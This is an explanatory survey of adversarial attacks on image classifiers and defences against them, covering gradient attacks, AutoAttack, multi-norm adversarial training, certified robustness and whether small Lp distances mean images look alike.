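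One step needs only one gradient, which made the method fast enough to use during training. It relies on the slopes at x staying accurate out to ε. A tester can turn it into a minimum-norm attack by trying different values of ε, but *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) points out that it may miss the smallest perturbation because it searches along only one direction. When Carlini and Wagner tried this with random target classes, it succeeded on 42% of MNIST images, 51% of CIFAR-10 images and 2% of ImageNet images. An iterative version by Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, which takes small steps and recomputes the gradient's signs after each one, succeeded on 100%, 100% and 99%, respectively.

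Projected gradient descent, or PGD, is this iterative attack with a random starting point inside the perturbation set. Mądry and colleagues made it the centre of their 2017 work on adversarial training. Each step is

x_next = Π( x_now + α·sign(∇ₓL(θ, x_now, y)) ),

where α is the step size and Π, the projection, moves the result to the nearest allowed image. In L-infinity this only means cutting each value back to within ε of the original and to the pixel range. If ε is 0.1 and α is 0.04, a value that moves the same way three times would reach 0.12, and the projection returns it to 0.1. An L2 version follows the scaled gradient and shortens δ whenever it grows longer than ε.

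The random start matters because the loss has many separate peaks within the budget. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 starting points for each of several images. The peaks they found were far apart but nearly equal in height, and they conjectured that no attack using only gradients would find much better ones. For CIFAR-10, they used 20 steps of 2/255 within a budget of 8/255. A network they had trained against PGD classified 56.1% of images correctly under the fast gradient sign method and 45.8% under PGD, so testing with only the one-step attack would overstate its accuracy under attack by about 10 percentage points. More computation also strengthened the attack on MNIST. Accuracy was 93.2% with 40 steps from one start and 89.3% with 100 steps from 20 starts.

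Carlini and Wagner also built a minimum-norm attack for L-infinity. Adding ‖δ‖∞ to the objective works badly because the norm penalises only the largest entry. While the optimiser reduces that entry, another grows past it, and the search oscillates between them. Their attack instead penalises the amount by which each entry exceeds a threshold τ, and lowers τ by 10% whenever all entries are below it. The attack always succeeded, with average L-infinity changes of 0.16 on MNIST, 0.013 on CIFAR-10 and 0.006 on ImageNet. The iterative sign method needed 0.19, 0.014 and 0.01, so the improvement on the two smaller datasets was modest.

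### L0: choosing which pixels to change

L0 counts a changed pixel as one however small the change is, so it gives an optimiser no useful gradient. An attack has to choose which pixels to change and how much to change each one.

The saliency-map attack of Papernot and colleagues, from *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2015), changes pixels two at a time. For each pair, it sums the slopes of the target class's output with respect to both pixels (α) and does the same for all the other outputs (β). Among pairs with positive α and negative β, it picks the one with the largest −αβ. It turns both pixels fully on and repeats until the network outputs the target class or the attack reaches its limit.

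Pairs are useful because one pixel can offset a flaw in the other. In the paper's example, one pixel raises the target output by 5 but also raises the others by 0.1. A second lowers the others by 6 but also lowers the target by 0.5. Neither qualifies alone, but the pair does, with α = 4.5 and β = −5.9.

The test used 30,000 MNIST digits, with one attack per digit for each of the nine wrong classes, making 270,000 attacks on LeNet, a small convolutional network. Each attack could change up to 14.5% of the pixels. Of these attacks, 97.10% succeeded, and those changed 32 of the 784 pixels on average. In a smaller test that turned pixels off instead of on, 64.7% succeeded.

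Carlini and Wagner's L0 attack works in the opposite direction, starting with all the pixels and removing them one at a time. It first runs their L2 attack, which can change every pixel. It then estimates how much each pixel's change contributes by multiplying the change by the objective's gradient at that pixel. The pixel that contributes least is restored to its original value, and the attack can't change it again. These steps repeat until the L2 attack fails with the remaining pixels. This finds a small set of pixels, but not necessarily the smallest.

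On their networks this took an average of 16 pixels on MNIST and 13 on CIFAR-10, compared with 56 and 58 for the saliency-map attack. On ImageNet it reached every random target class by changing an average of 410 pixels, less than half a percent of the picture. The saliency-map attack could not run there because comparing every pair of values would take about 2³⁶ operations per step.

The one-pixel attack has a fixed budget of one pixel, the smallest possible. In *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks*, Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2017) search for the pixel position and colour that most raise the probability of a target class. They use differential evolution, which needs only the network's output probabilities, not its gradients. The search starts with 400 candidates, each made of two coordinates and three colour values. In each of up to 100 rounds, it combines existing candidates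 into new ones and keeps a new one only if it scores better than its parent.

The attack's most quoted success rates, 63.53% to 72.85% for three networks, come from a version of CIFAR-10 with noisy and otherwise altered images, and they include images that the networks already got wrong. Random guessing with 100 tries per image succeeded on 49.70% of that set for one network. On the original test set, using only correctly classified images, Su and colleagues report success rates of 22.60%, 35.20% and 31.40%. These are better estimates of how often changing one pixel is enough, and they are still high given that each image has 1,024 pixels. On ImageNet, the attack succeeded on about 16% of 150 images against AlexNet, an early deep network.

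### L1: shrinking small changes to zero

L1 received little attention until Chen, Sharma and colleagues (2017), in *EAD*, added it to the Carlini–Wagner objective. Their elastic-net attack solves

minimise c·f(x + δ) + β‖δ‖₁ + ‖δ‖₂²,

with the same logit-based f. Setting β to zero gives back the L2 attack. A larger β favours changes to fewer values, because the L1 term charges the same price for each unit of change, while the L2 term charges very little for tiny ones.

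The L1 term's slope is undefined at zero, and the tanh trick did not handle this well. Chen and colleagues therefore begin each update with an ordinary gradient step on the other two terms only. They then reset any value within β of its original to that original, and move every other value β closer to its original. If the gradient step leaves changes of (−0.30, 0.08, −0.04, −0.02) and β is 0.05, the result is (−0.25, 0.03, 0, 0). Many values end up exactly unchanged, which almost never happens with a plain gradient step.

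Against undefended networks, the attack succeeded about as often as the best L2 and L-infinity attacks. It did especially well when Chen and colleagues made adversarial examples on one MNIST network and tried them on another protected by defensive distillation. Nearly 99% of those examples worked.

The paper also compares the attack with an L1 version of the fast gradient method, but this is a weak baseline because it scales the whole gradient to an L1 length of ε instead of applying all of ε to the steepest value. On the four-pixel image, a scaled-gradient step of size 0.1 lowers the score by 0.21, while the single-pixel step lowers it by 0.30. Neither step accounts for the pixel range, which matters greatly at an L1 budget of 12. Croce and Hein derived a step in 2021 that does account for it, and that moves one value after another to the end of its range.

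### How weak attacks made defences look sound

Defensive distillation shows that a weak attack can make a defense look much stronger than it is. The defender trains a network with its logits divided by a constant T, often 100, before the softmax, then trains a second network of the same design, with the same T, to reproduce the first one's probabilities. After training, the defender sets T back to 1. In early tests, this cut the success rate of attacks from 95% to 0.5%.

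Carlini and Wagner found that distillation had not removed the adversarial examples. Training with T made the logits about 100 times larger, so without T the softmax gave the winning class a probability of almost exactly 1. The gradient became so small that it was rounded to zero in 32-bit arithmetic, and attacks that followed the gradient of the probabilities had no direction to follow. All three of Carlini and Wagner's attacks, which use logits, succeeded on every image. Distillation increased the average L2 change they needed from 1.76 to 2.2 on MNIST and from 0.33 to 0.60 on CIFAR-10, far less protection than the early tests suggested. The fast gradient sign method still failed after Carlini and Wagner divided the logits by T again, and they could not explain why.

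A network can also learn to resist only the attack used to train it. Goodfellow and colleagues trained an MNIST network on fast gradient sign examples and reduced its error rate under that attack from 89.4% to 17.9%. But networks that Mądry and colleagues trained this way with large perturbation budgets showed no resistance to PGD. The one-step attack produces a narrow range of perturbations, which a network can learn to recognise while remaining vulnerable to others.

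Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues saw the same measurement problem when they gave a CIFAR-10 network extra training on fast gradient sign examples. The network seemed to become much more robust when tested with the fast gradient method. DeepFool showed a smaller gain, as well as a loss of robustness after the first round of training that the fast gradient test did not detect.

### AutoAttack

PGD is much stronger than a single step, but its results depend on the step size, the number of steps and the loss, all of which a defence's designers choose for themselves. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, introduced AutoAttack to remove those choices. Given a norm and a budget, its standard version runs four attacks:

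- PGD on the cross-entropy loss, with a step size that shrinks automatically when progress stalls
- a targeted version of the same attack, with a loss based on ratios of logits
- Croce and Hein's fast adaptive boundary attack, a minimum-norm method in the tradition of DeepFool
- Square Attack, a black-box method that tries random square-shaped changes and keeps those that help

AutoAttack runs four attacks, and an image counts towards robust accuracy only if the network classifies it correctly after all of them. Its boundary attack searches for the smallest change that causes a misclassification, and AutoAttack then checks whether that change fits within ε. Square Attack uses no gradients, so it can expose a defence that only hides them.

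The ratio loss addresses the problem that distillation exposed. In its simplest form, it divides the gap between the correct class's logit and the largest wrong one by the gap between the largest and third-largest logits. If the correct class has a logit of 8 and the next two largest are 3 and 1, the ratio is 5/7. Multiplying all the logits by 100 leaves the ratio unchanged but shrinks the cross-entropy gradient to about e^(−500), which is too small to store as a 32-bit number.

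Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 published models. In all cases but one, robust accuracy was lower than the original papers had reported, often by more than 10 percentage points. Most of the original evaluations had used PGD or a similar attack, so the difference came largely from how well people had run their tests.

AutoAttack gives every model the same test, but its result is only an upper bound on robust accuracy, because an attacker who studies a particular defence may find a weak point that the test misses. The gap was small for the RobustBench model that lost about two percentage points under an adapted attack, but it can be much larger for a defence that makes random choices or changes itself while running.

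### Evaluation in 2025 and 2026, and the sparse norms

PGD and AutoAttack remain the usual tests for L-infinity and L2. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (December 2025) still described PGD as the standard benchmark attack, and RobustBench's 2026 rankings still use AutoAttack. Newer work has compared attacks more carefully and developed better tests for L0 and L1.

*AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 100 implementations of gradient-based attacks, in over 800 configurations, under all four norms. It limited how many times each attack could query the model, so that a slow attack could not score better by running longer. The benchmark scores an attack by how close its perturbations come to the smallest that any of the attacks found. Only a few attacks did consistently well, and some implementations had faults that kept them from finding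 better solutions or from running at all. Two implementations of the same attack can give different results, so the attack's name is not enough to identify a test.

Croce and Hein had already produced an L1 version of AutoAttack in *Mind the Box*, but an L0 version took longer. *Adversarial Robustness Assessment* (2019) had argued that L-infinity tests alone were not enough, because networks behave differently when an attacker can change only a few pixels. Zhong, Huang and Liu (2024) adapted PGD to L0 by updating the mask that selects the pixels separately from the size of the change at each one. They combined this attack with a random search to form Sparse-AutoAttack, which, like the original, counts an image as robust only if every attack fails.

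The minimum-norm attack σ-zero, presented by Cinà and colleagues at a 2025 conference, makes L0 usable in a gradient search by replacing the count of changed values with a smooth approximation. The approximation is the sum of δᵢ²/(δᵢ² + σ) over all values, where σ is a small constant. With σ = 0.001, a change of 0.5 counts as 0.996 and a change of 0.01 as 0.09, so the sum is close to the count. After each gradient step, the attack resets changes below a threshold to zero, raising the threshold while the attack is succeeding and lowering it when it fails. Using an ordinary gradient search instead of the 2016 attack's slow pixel-by-pixel elimination makes minimum-norm L0 tests practical on large images.

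## Whether protection under one norm carries over to the others

In experiments, protection against one norm usually carries over to the others only in part, and sometimes hardly at all. Adversarial training requires choosing a norm and budget in advance, so a carmaker might train its sign classifier against faint L-infinity noise and then face an attacker who changes a few pixels by a lot.

### Objectives for one norm and for several

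Adversarial training minimises the average loss under the worst perturbation in a set S. For a single norm, S is the ball ‖δ‖_p ≤ ε_p.

Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, extend this to several perturbation sets S₁, …, S_n in two ways:

- Worst case: minimise over θ the average of [ the maximum over δ in any of the sets of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].
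- Average: minimise over θ the average of [ (1/n) × the sum over i of the maximum over δ in Sᵢ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

Both methods attack each training image once per set. Worst-case training then uses only the altered image with the highest loss, while average training uses all of them. The computation needed for the attacks grows in proportion to the number of sets.

Testers can also report either average accuracy over norms or union accuracy, which is the share of images that the network classifies correctly under every attack in every norm. The average can be far higher. One of Tramèr and Boneh's networks averaged 38.2% over three norms, but its union accuracy was 6.8%. *Generalist++* (2025) uses "union" for the average of the L-infinity and L2 results, so its "union" figures are not comparable with union accuracy as defined here.

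### What one norm's training does under another

Tramèr and Boneh trained MNIST networks with budgets of 0.3 in L-infinity, 10 in L1 and 2 in L2, then attacked each network under all three norms. The table gives accuracy in percent on 1,000 test images.

| Trained against | Unaltered | L-infinity | L1 | L2 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 99.4 | 0.0 | 12.4 | 8.5 | 0.0 |
| L-infinity | 99.1 | 91.1 | 12.1 | 11.3 | 6.8 |
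| L1 | 98.9 | 0.0 | 78.5 | 50.6 | 0.0 |
| L2 | 98.5 | 0.4 | 68.0 | 71.8 | 0.4 |
| All three, average | 97.3 | 76.7 | 53.9 | 58.3 | 49.9 |
| All three, worst case | 97.2 | 71.7 | 62.6 | 56.0 | 52.4 |

Training against L-infinity attacks gave almost no protection against L1 or L2 attacks. Training against L1 attacks helped against L2 attacks, and vice versa, but neither protected against L-infinity attacks.

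Under PGD in L2, the L-infinity network still scored 78.1%, but an attack that uses only the predicted class reduced that to 14.0%, so testing with PGD alone would have hidden part of the network's weakness. Its first layer had learned to ignore a black pixel until it brightened past 0.3, the most that the L-infinity attacker could add. An L2 attacker can brighten a pixel by more than that, but the gradient at a black pixel is zero, so it doesn't show which pixels to brighten. Researchers call this gradient masking. The networks trained against all three norms learned the same thresholding, which partly explains their poor union accuracy.

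On CIFAR-10, Tramèr and Boneh used budgets of 4/255 in L-infinity, half the customary size, and about 7.8 in L1.

| Trained against | Unaltered | L-infinity | L1 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | 92.0 | 71.0 | 16.4 | 16.4 |
| L1 | 90.8 | 53.4 | 66.2 | 53.1 |
| Both, average | 91.1 | 64.1 | 60.8 | 59.4 |
| Both, worst case | 91.2 | 65.7 | 62.5 | 61.1 |

Here, L1 training gave substantial protection against L-infinity attacks, but L-infinity training did not do the same against L1. If the two norms did not conflict, one network could match the better specialist under each norm, and its union accuracy could reach 66.2%. Worst-case training fell five points short of that and lost almost no accuracy on unaltered images. The jointly trained networks reached 100% accuracy on their training images, so they could fit both kinds of attack, but they did not generalise well to new images.

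Running two specialist networks side by side does not solve the problem. When they disagree, the system has to choose between them, and an attacker can exploit that choice.

### A case where the conflict is unavoidable

Tramèr and Boneh proved that, for some data, no classifier can resist both L-infinity and L1 attacks. In their example the label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Each input has one strong value and d faint ones:

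- x₀ equals y with probability p₀, and −y otherwise.
- x₁, …, x_d are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean yη and variance 1, where η = α/√d for some constant α.

With d = 10,000, α = 2 and p₀ = 0.95, η is 0.02. A classifier that uses only x₀ is right 95% of the time, while one that adds up the faint values is right 97.7% of the time. This is because the sum of the faint values has a mean of 200 in the direction of the label and a standard deviation of 100.

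The L-infinity attacker can change each value by up to 2η, or 0.04. This barely moves x₀, but shifting every faint value by 0.04 turns an average sum of 200 into −200. The L1 attacker can change the values by a total of 2, which is enough to flip x₀ from 1 to −1 but moves the sum by at most 2. The classifier that relies on x₀ therefore withstands the L-infinity attacker but fails against the L1 attacker, and the reverse is true of the classifier that relies on the sum.

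The proof shows that no classifier can avoid this. An input is (+, −) if its strong value looks like label +1 and its faint values look like label −1. The L-infinity attacker can turn an input labelled +1 into (+, −) by shifting the faint values, and the L1 attacker can turn an input labelled −1 into (+, −) by flipping x₀. The resulting inputs have exactly the same distribution, so any label a classifier gives them is wrong for one of the two attacks.

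Let a be the share of (+, −) inputs that the classifier labels +1, and b the share of (−, +) inputs that it labels +1. Its accuracy is then

- (1 + a − b)/2 against the L-infinity attack
- (1 + b − a)/2 against the L1 attack.

These add up to 1, so the average accuracy under the two attacks is at most 50%, no better than guessing. The argument extends to other pairs of dual norms Lp and Lq with p below 2, but not to L2 alone, which is its own dual.

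The result depends on the budgets. With an L-infinity budget of 0.01 instead of 0.04, the attacker would lower the average sum only to 100. The classifier that adds up the faint values would still be right about 84% of the time, and it would also resist the L1 attacker. The proof also assumes that the input contains no other information about the label, such as a moderately strong value that survives both attacks.

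A more basic objection is that the attacks in this example destroy real evidence. Even an ideal observer who knew the distribution could not recover the label from a (+, −) input without knowing which attacker had produced it. Adversarial examples are supposed to leave the right answer clear to a person, and people can usually read a digit after either kind of perturbation. The theorem therefore shows that a conflict between norms is possible, but not that it is unavoidable for photographs. Tramèr and Boneh call such distributions much simpler than real data. They suspect that networks are vulnerable because they rely on superficial statistics with similar properties.

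Later work sometimes uses a weaker notion of conflict. *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (2025) calls perturbations mutually exclusive when improving robustness to one reduces robustness to the other "under fixed optimization conditions". This definition concerns a training procedure, whereas Tramèr and Boneh's covers every possible classifier.

### Better ways to train on several norms

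Maini, Wong and Kolter (2020) replaced the separate attacks with a single attack, multi steepest descent. At each step, it computes the best move under each norm and keeps the one that raises the loss most. On CIFAR-10, with budgets of 0.03 in L-infinity, 0.5 in L2 and 12 in L1, the method reached a union accuracy of 47.0%, compared with 40.6% for earlier methods.

Croce and Hein's 2021 work on quick fine-tuning trains against only L1 and L-infinity, the two extremes. A linear classifier shows why this can also protect against L2. Suppose it has margin m and weights w, and withstands budgets of ε∞ and ε₁. From the distance formula, ‖w‖₁ ≤ m/ε∞ and ‖w‖∞ ≤ m/ε₁. For any list of numbers, ‖w‖₂² ≤ ‖w‖₁‖w‖∞, so

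L2 distance to the boundary = m/‖w‖₂ ≥ √(ε₁ε∞).

With the usual CIFAR-10 budgets of 12 for L1 and 8/255 for L-infinity, the right-hand side is 0.61, which exceeds the usual L2 budget of 0.5. Deep networks are only roughly linear near an image, so this suggests they are protected but does not guarantee it. Tramèr and Boneh tested the approximation by letting an attacker split its budget between L1 and L-infinity changes. Splitting the budget cannot help against a linear classifier, and it helped only a little against their CIFAR-10 network, whose accuracy fell from 61.1% to 58.0%.

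Croce and Hein found that three passes through the CIFAR-10 training data could turn a network robust to one norm into one robust to all three, with union accuracy above 51%. On ImageNet, one pass was enough. Jiang and Singh (2024) later reached union accuracy of 53.3% on CIFAR-10 and 29.1% on ImageNet by fine-tuning with their RAMP method. When they trained a small network from scratch on CIFAR-10, its union accuracy was 44.6% and its accuracy on unaltered images was 81.2%. Because architectures and training data differ, it is hard to say how much of the gap between these networks and the best single-norm networks comes from covering more norms.

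*S2O* (2026) extends RAMP with a term based on the statistics of the network's weights and reports the best union accuracy so far at two sets of budgets. The first set, 2/255 in L-infinity, 0.5 in L2 and 12 in L1, effectively tests only two norms. Changing every value in a CIFAR-10 image by 2/255 produces a change with an L2 length of only 0.43, so the L2 budget already allows every change that the L-infinity budget allows. The second set, 8/255, 1.5 and 12, tests all three norms.

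### Current robust accuracy

In Croce and colleagues' CIFAR-10 model tables, the highest scores come from networks trained for the norm being tested. The top model in their ImageNet table for L-infinity has 59.68% robust accuracy and 78.62% accuracy on unaltered images. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports much higher figures for a billion-parameter network trained only against L-infinity.

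| Images, norm and budget | Robust accuracy | Unaltered images | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity, 8/255 | 73.71% | 93.68% | Croce and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10, L2, 0.5 | 84.97% | 95.54% | Croce and colleagues |
| ImageNet, L-infinity, 4/255 | 71.0% | 83.9% | Wang and colleagues |
| ImageNet, L2, 2 | 70.4% | 83.9% | Wang and colleagues |

Attacks at these budgets lower the accuracy of the leading CIFAR-10 models by about 20 percentage points in L-infinity and 11 in L2. The two budgets are separate conventions, so the smaller drop doesn't mean that L2 attacks are inherently weaker.

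Robust training also lowers accuracy on unaltered images. *VanillaBench* compared the listed models with ordinary networks of the same or a similar architecture. The robust models' accuracy was lower by an average of 7.6 points for CIFAR-10 in L-infinity, 3.5 for CIFAR-10 in L2 and 8.5 for ImageNet in L-infinity. About half of the comparisons across the benchmark used a related architecture because no figure existed for the exact one.

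#### Synthetic images

Much of the recent progress on CIFAR-10 comes from training on images made by diffusion models, which generate them by gradually removing noise. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (Huang, Chen and Lin, 2026) lists results for networks trained only against L-infinity attacks. Without synthetic images, one network scored 55.27% in L-infinity and 62.28% in L2. With 20 million synthetic images, a similar network scored 67.31% and 70.25%. A larger network with 50 million reached 70.69% in L-infinity, but its L2 score was no better, at 69.78%. The network with the highest L2 score in the table above has the same architecture as this larger network and also trained on diffusion images, but against L2 attacks. It scored 84.97% in L2, and the 15-point difference is a good measure of how much protection can still be lost by training against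 the wrong norm.

Huang and colleagues also trained classifiers to match the internal representations of a diffusion model. Their best CIFAR-10 network scored 72.03% against L-infinity attacks, 73.68% against L2 attacks and 95.13% on unaltered images. On ImageNet, two of their networks had similar L-infinity scores of 56.42% and 55.53%, but their L2 scores were 47.64% and 55.81%. How networks rank under one norm can therefore be a poor guide to how they rank under the other.

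More synthetic data may not improve robustness much further. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) fitted curves to the results of many training runs and used them to plan the leading CIFAR-10 L-infinity model, which they trained on 300 million synthetic images. They also used the curves to predict that robust accuracy would level off near 90%. Reaching that level with their methods would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, compared with just over 10²¹ for their best model. People also scored about 90% in a small study they ran, because some attacked images no longer fit their original labels.

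#### Larger models and captions

Wang and colleagues reduced the computation needed for large-scale training by starting with small images and one-step attacks, then briefly fine-tuning on full-size images with stronger attacks. Most of their roughly one billion training images came from the web and had captions instead of class labels. They used the text half of CLIP, a model that matches pictures with descriptions, to turn each caption into a training target.

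The resulting network improved on the best earlier L-infinity-trained models by 11.4 points in L-infinity, 14.2 in L2 and 12.9 in L1. Scale therefore also raised protection under L2 and L1, which the training never used. The L1 score was still only 46.7%, even though the budget of 75 was well below the 255 that Croce and Hein use. Comparisons with other models are rough because the last stage of training also used images of 336 by 336 pixels instead of the usual 224 by 224.

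Architecture also affects how well protection carries over. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, Singh, Croce and Hein (2023) took several networks whose first layer cuts an image into patches and replaced that layer with a short series of convolutions. This made the networks more robust to L-infinity attacks, with even larger gains against attacks they had not trained on.

Training on captions alone does not make general-purpose vision-language models robust. In *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models*, PGD changes to the image made both LLaVA-1.5 and Llama 3.2 Vision less accurate at answering questions about pictures. Llama started with lower accuracy, but its accuracy fell less. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) found attacks substantially stronger in 32-bit arithmetic than in 16-bit, so testing such models at low precision can overstate their robustness.

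### What a certificate proves

Robust accuracy only shows that the attacks tried so far failed, whereas a certificate proves that no perturbation within a stated distance can change the answer. The distance formula provides a certificate for a linear classifier, and randomised smoothing, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter developed in 2019, provides one for any classifier.

The method adds random noise to the image many times, classifies every noisy copy and returns the commonest answer. The noise is Gaussian, with the same standard deviation σ for every pixel value. Suppose the classifier answers "stop sign" on a share p of all possible noisy copies, with p above one half. An attacker who adds δ moves the centre of the cloud of noisy copies. Among all classifiers with the same p, the one that loses the most "stop sign" votes has a flat boundary at right angles to δ. Even for this classifier,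 the share after the attack is

Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖₂/σ ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. The share stays above one half, and the answer stays the same, as long as

‖δ‖₂ < σΦ⁻¹(p).

With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, the certified L2 radius is 0.64. In practice, the method estimates p from a finite number of noisy copies of the input, so it uses a lower bound on p, and the certificate holds with a chosen confidence, such as 99.9%. The certificate applies only to the smoothed classifier, and it guarantees that the prediction stays the same within this radius, though that prediction may be wrong.

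The guarantee is in the L2 norm because a Gaussian noise cloud looks the same from every direction, so the overlap between the original cloud and the shifted one depends only on the Euclidean distance between their centres. Converting the guarantee to another norm gives a weak result. On a CIFAR-10 image, an L2 radius of 0.64 guarantees an L-infinity radius of only 0.64/√3,072, or about 3/255. To certify 8/255 this way with σ = 0.5, the classifier would have to give the same answer on about 99.97% of noisy copies. In L1, the guaranteed radius is only 0.64, far below the customary 12.

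Noise with a different distribution gives a certificate in a different norm. Adding uniform noise between −λ and λ to each pixel value spreads the noisy copies evenly over a cube. Shifting the cube by δ moves at most a fraction ‖δ‖₁/(2λ) of its volume outside the original cube, so the answer cannot change while ‖δ‖₁ < 2λ(p − ½). With λ = 1 and p = 0.9, this certifies an L1 radius of 0.8.

Certificates can cover several norms at once. In 2019, Croce and Hein trained ReLU networks for provable robustness under the L1 and L-infinity norms, then used the geometry of the two certified regions to derive guarantees for every Lp norm with p ≥ 1. Covering several norms usually means certifying smaller perturbations or using more computation. Huang and colleagues note that certified defences often run slowly or resist actual attacks less well than adversarially trained networks, and Tramèr and Boneh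 expected this shortfall to grow with the number of perturbation types.

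## Whether a small distance means that two images look the same

Robust accuracy and certificates both describe how a classifier behaves on images within a fixed distance of the original. The usual argument for counting a changed answer on such an image as an error has three premises:

1. If the perturbation is within the budget, the altered image looks the same as the original.
2. Images that look the same have the same right label.
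3. The classifier labelled the original correctly.

If a small distance means that two images look the same, they should have the same label, and a different answer on the altered image is wrong. Researchers then don't have to ask people about every new image. As Peng, Zheng and Zhang (2018) explain in *Structure-Preserving Transformation*, an attacker cannot know the right label of a new image until people have seen it, so attackers usually start from a labelled image and stay close to it.

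The first premise fails if two images can be close in the norm and show different things. Two images may also look the same and be far apart in the norm. This possibility does not affect the argument, but anyone who claims that a norm-based defence stops all invisible changes must rule it out.

### Close images that people label differently

Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, tested whether a small distance means that two images look the same. Each of 399 people labelled 25 small images, all of one kind: unaltered images, adversarial examples meant to fool only a network, or images with changes of about the same size meant to fool people as well. For L0, a member of the team edited MNIST digits by hand. For L2 and L-infinity, the team made both kinds of altered image from CIFAR-10 with gradient attacks, steering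 one attack towards a high score on SSIM, a standard index of how similar two images look, and the other towards a low score.

The table gives the average share of images that people labelled correctly.

| Norm and size of change | Unaltered | Meant to fool the network | Meant to fool people too |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0, under 5% of pixels on average | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| L2, 6 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
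| L-infinity, 0.1 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

Changes of the same size can therefore leave an image easy to label or make most people mislabel it. The L2 size is about twelve times the customary CIFAR-10 budget and the L-infinity size about three times, and Sharif and colleagues accept that smaller limits might make fooling people impossible. The L0 result is harder to dismiss, because the hand edits changed no more pixels than the saliency-map attack usually does.

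If people change their answer and the classifier does not, the classifier is wrong. Researchers call such an image an invariance-based adversarial example:

C(x′) = C(x) = y, but people give x′ a label other than y.

This is the reverse of an ordinary adversarial example.

Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, introduced the idea without limiting the size of the change. They built an invertible network, whose final values contain enough information to reconstruct the image. Only 1,000 of those values are logits for the ImageNet classes, and the classifier ignores the rest. The researchers combined the logits of one photograph with the ignored values of another and ran the network backwards. The resulting image looked much like the second photograph but had exactly the same logits as the first. A gradient attack on an ordinary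 ResNet produced nearly the same effect.

Four months later, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, found such examples within norm budgets on MNIST. For each test digit, they rotated, shifted, sheared and resized training digits of other classes and picked the closest match. In the L0 attack, they copied only the groups of pixels needed to change the digit, an average of 25.9 pixels out of 784. In the L-infinity attack, they changed each pixel's value by up to 0.3, the usual MNIST budget, to bring it closer to the match.

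Forty people then labelled the modified images, mixed with unmodified digits. At least 70% of viewers agreed on a new digit for 48 of the 100 L0 images and 14 of the 100 L-infinity images. The paper's headline success rates of 55% and 21% are higher, apparently because they count any image for which a new digit got the most votes.

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, added 50 digits that one author altered by hand. With an L-infinity budget of 0.3, the manual changes succeeded 26% of the time, compared with 21% for the automatic ones. At 0.4 the rates were 88% and 37%, so the automatic search had missed many possible label changes.

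They then checked how often networks agreed with people on the images whose label had changed. On the 21 automatic images at 0.3, an undefended network agreed with people 33% of the time, while the network that Mądry and colleagues had trained against L-infinity attacks never did. The sample is small, and in the 2019 paper the undefended network had also scored 0%. A series of networks trained with increasing budgets provides better evidence that robust training contributes to the problem. The larger the budget, the less often the network agreed with people, and even networks trained with budgets below 0.1 did worse than an undefended one.

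The problem also affects certificates. One defence has a proof that its accuracy on MNIST stays at or above 87% for every L-infinity change of up to 0.4. On the 100 automatically generated images at that limit, it gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people only 63% of the time. On the 50 handmade images, it agreed with people 12% of the time. The proof is correct, but it assumes that the original label is still right for every image within that limit.

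A network can be this insensitive and still score well on MNIST because the dataset is so tidy. Tramèr and colleagues point out that the number of bright pixels helps identify an 8 in MNIST, and that this clue survives L-infinity changes of 0.4, though it has little to do with what makes a digit an 8. Training on slightly rotated and shifted digits made networks agree with people more often, but networks trained with large perturbation budgets still agreed with people less often than an undefended network did.

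For photographs, most known counterexamples need larger changes than the customary budgets allow. Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch with a pineapple using an L2 change of 19, while random noise with the same L2 norm was invisible. Jacobsen and colleagues replaced a tennis ball with a strawberry using a change of 23.2. The customary L2 budget for ImageNet is 2, about a tenth of these figures. Small objects can be covered with smaller changes. Smaller budgets also don't guarantee that an image will look the same. In a study by Bartoldson and colleagues, people classified only about 90% of attacked CIFAR-10 images correctly.

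### Similar images that are far apart

Take a 32-by-32 colour image of vertical stripes, each one pixel wide, alternating between black (0) and white (1). Now shift the pattern one pixel to the right, with a new stripe entering at the left edge. Every black pixel turns white and every white pixel turns black, so all 3,072 values change by 1:

‖δ‖∞ = 1 and ‖δ‖₂ = √(3,072 × 1²) ≈ 55.4.

The shift changes the image by the largest distance possible in either norm for an image of this size. That is 32 times the usual L-infinity budget of 8/255 and 111 times the usual L2 budget of 0.5, yet a person would see the same fine stripes in both images. A plain mid-grey square is closer to the original than the shifted copy is in both norms, at a distance of 0.5 in L-infinity and 27.7 in L2.

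Most pictures contain fewer sharp edges. If the stripes are eight pixels wide, the same shift changes only the 384 values along the edges. The L2 distance falls to 19.6, but the L-infinity distance is still 1 because a single black-to-white edge is enough. If the image fades evenly from black to white across its width, each value changes by only about 0.03. The distance therefore depends on both the picture and how far it moves.

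Sharif and colleagues measured how far two CIFAR-10 images, one of a dog and one of a horse, were from their originals after a small rotation and shift that fooled a network. Each altered image was at least 15.83 from its original in L2 distance and at least 0.87 in L-infinity distance.

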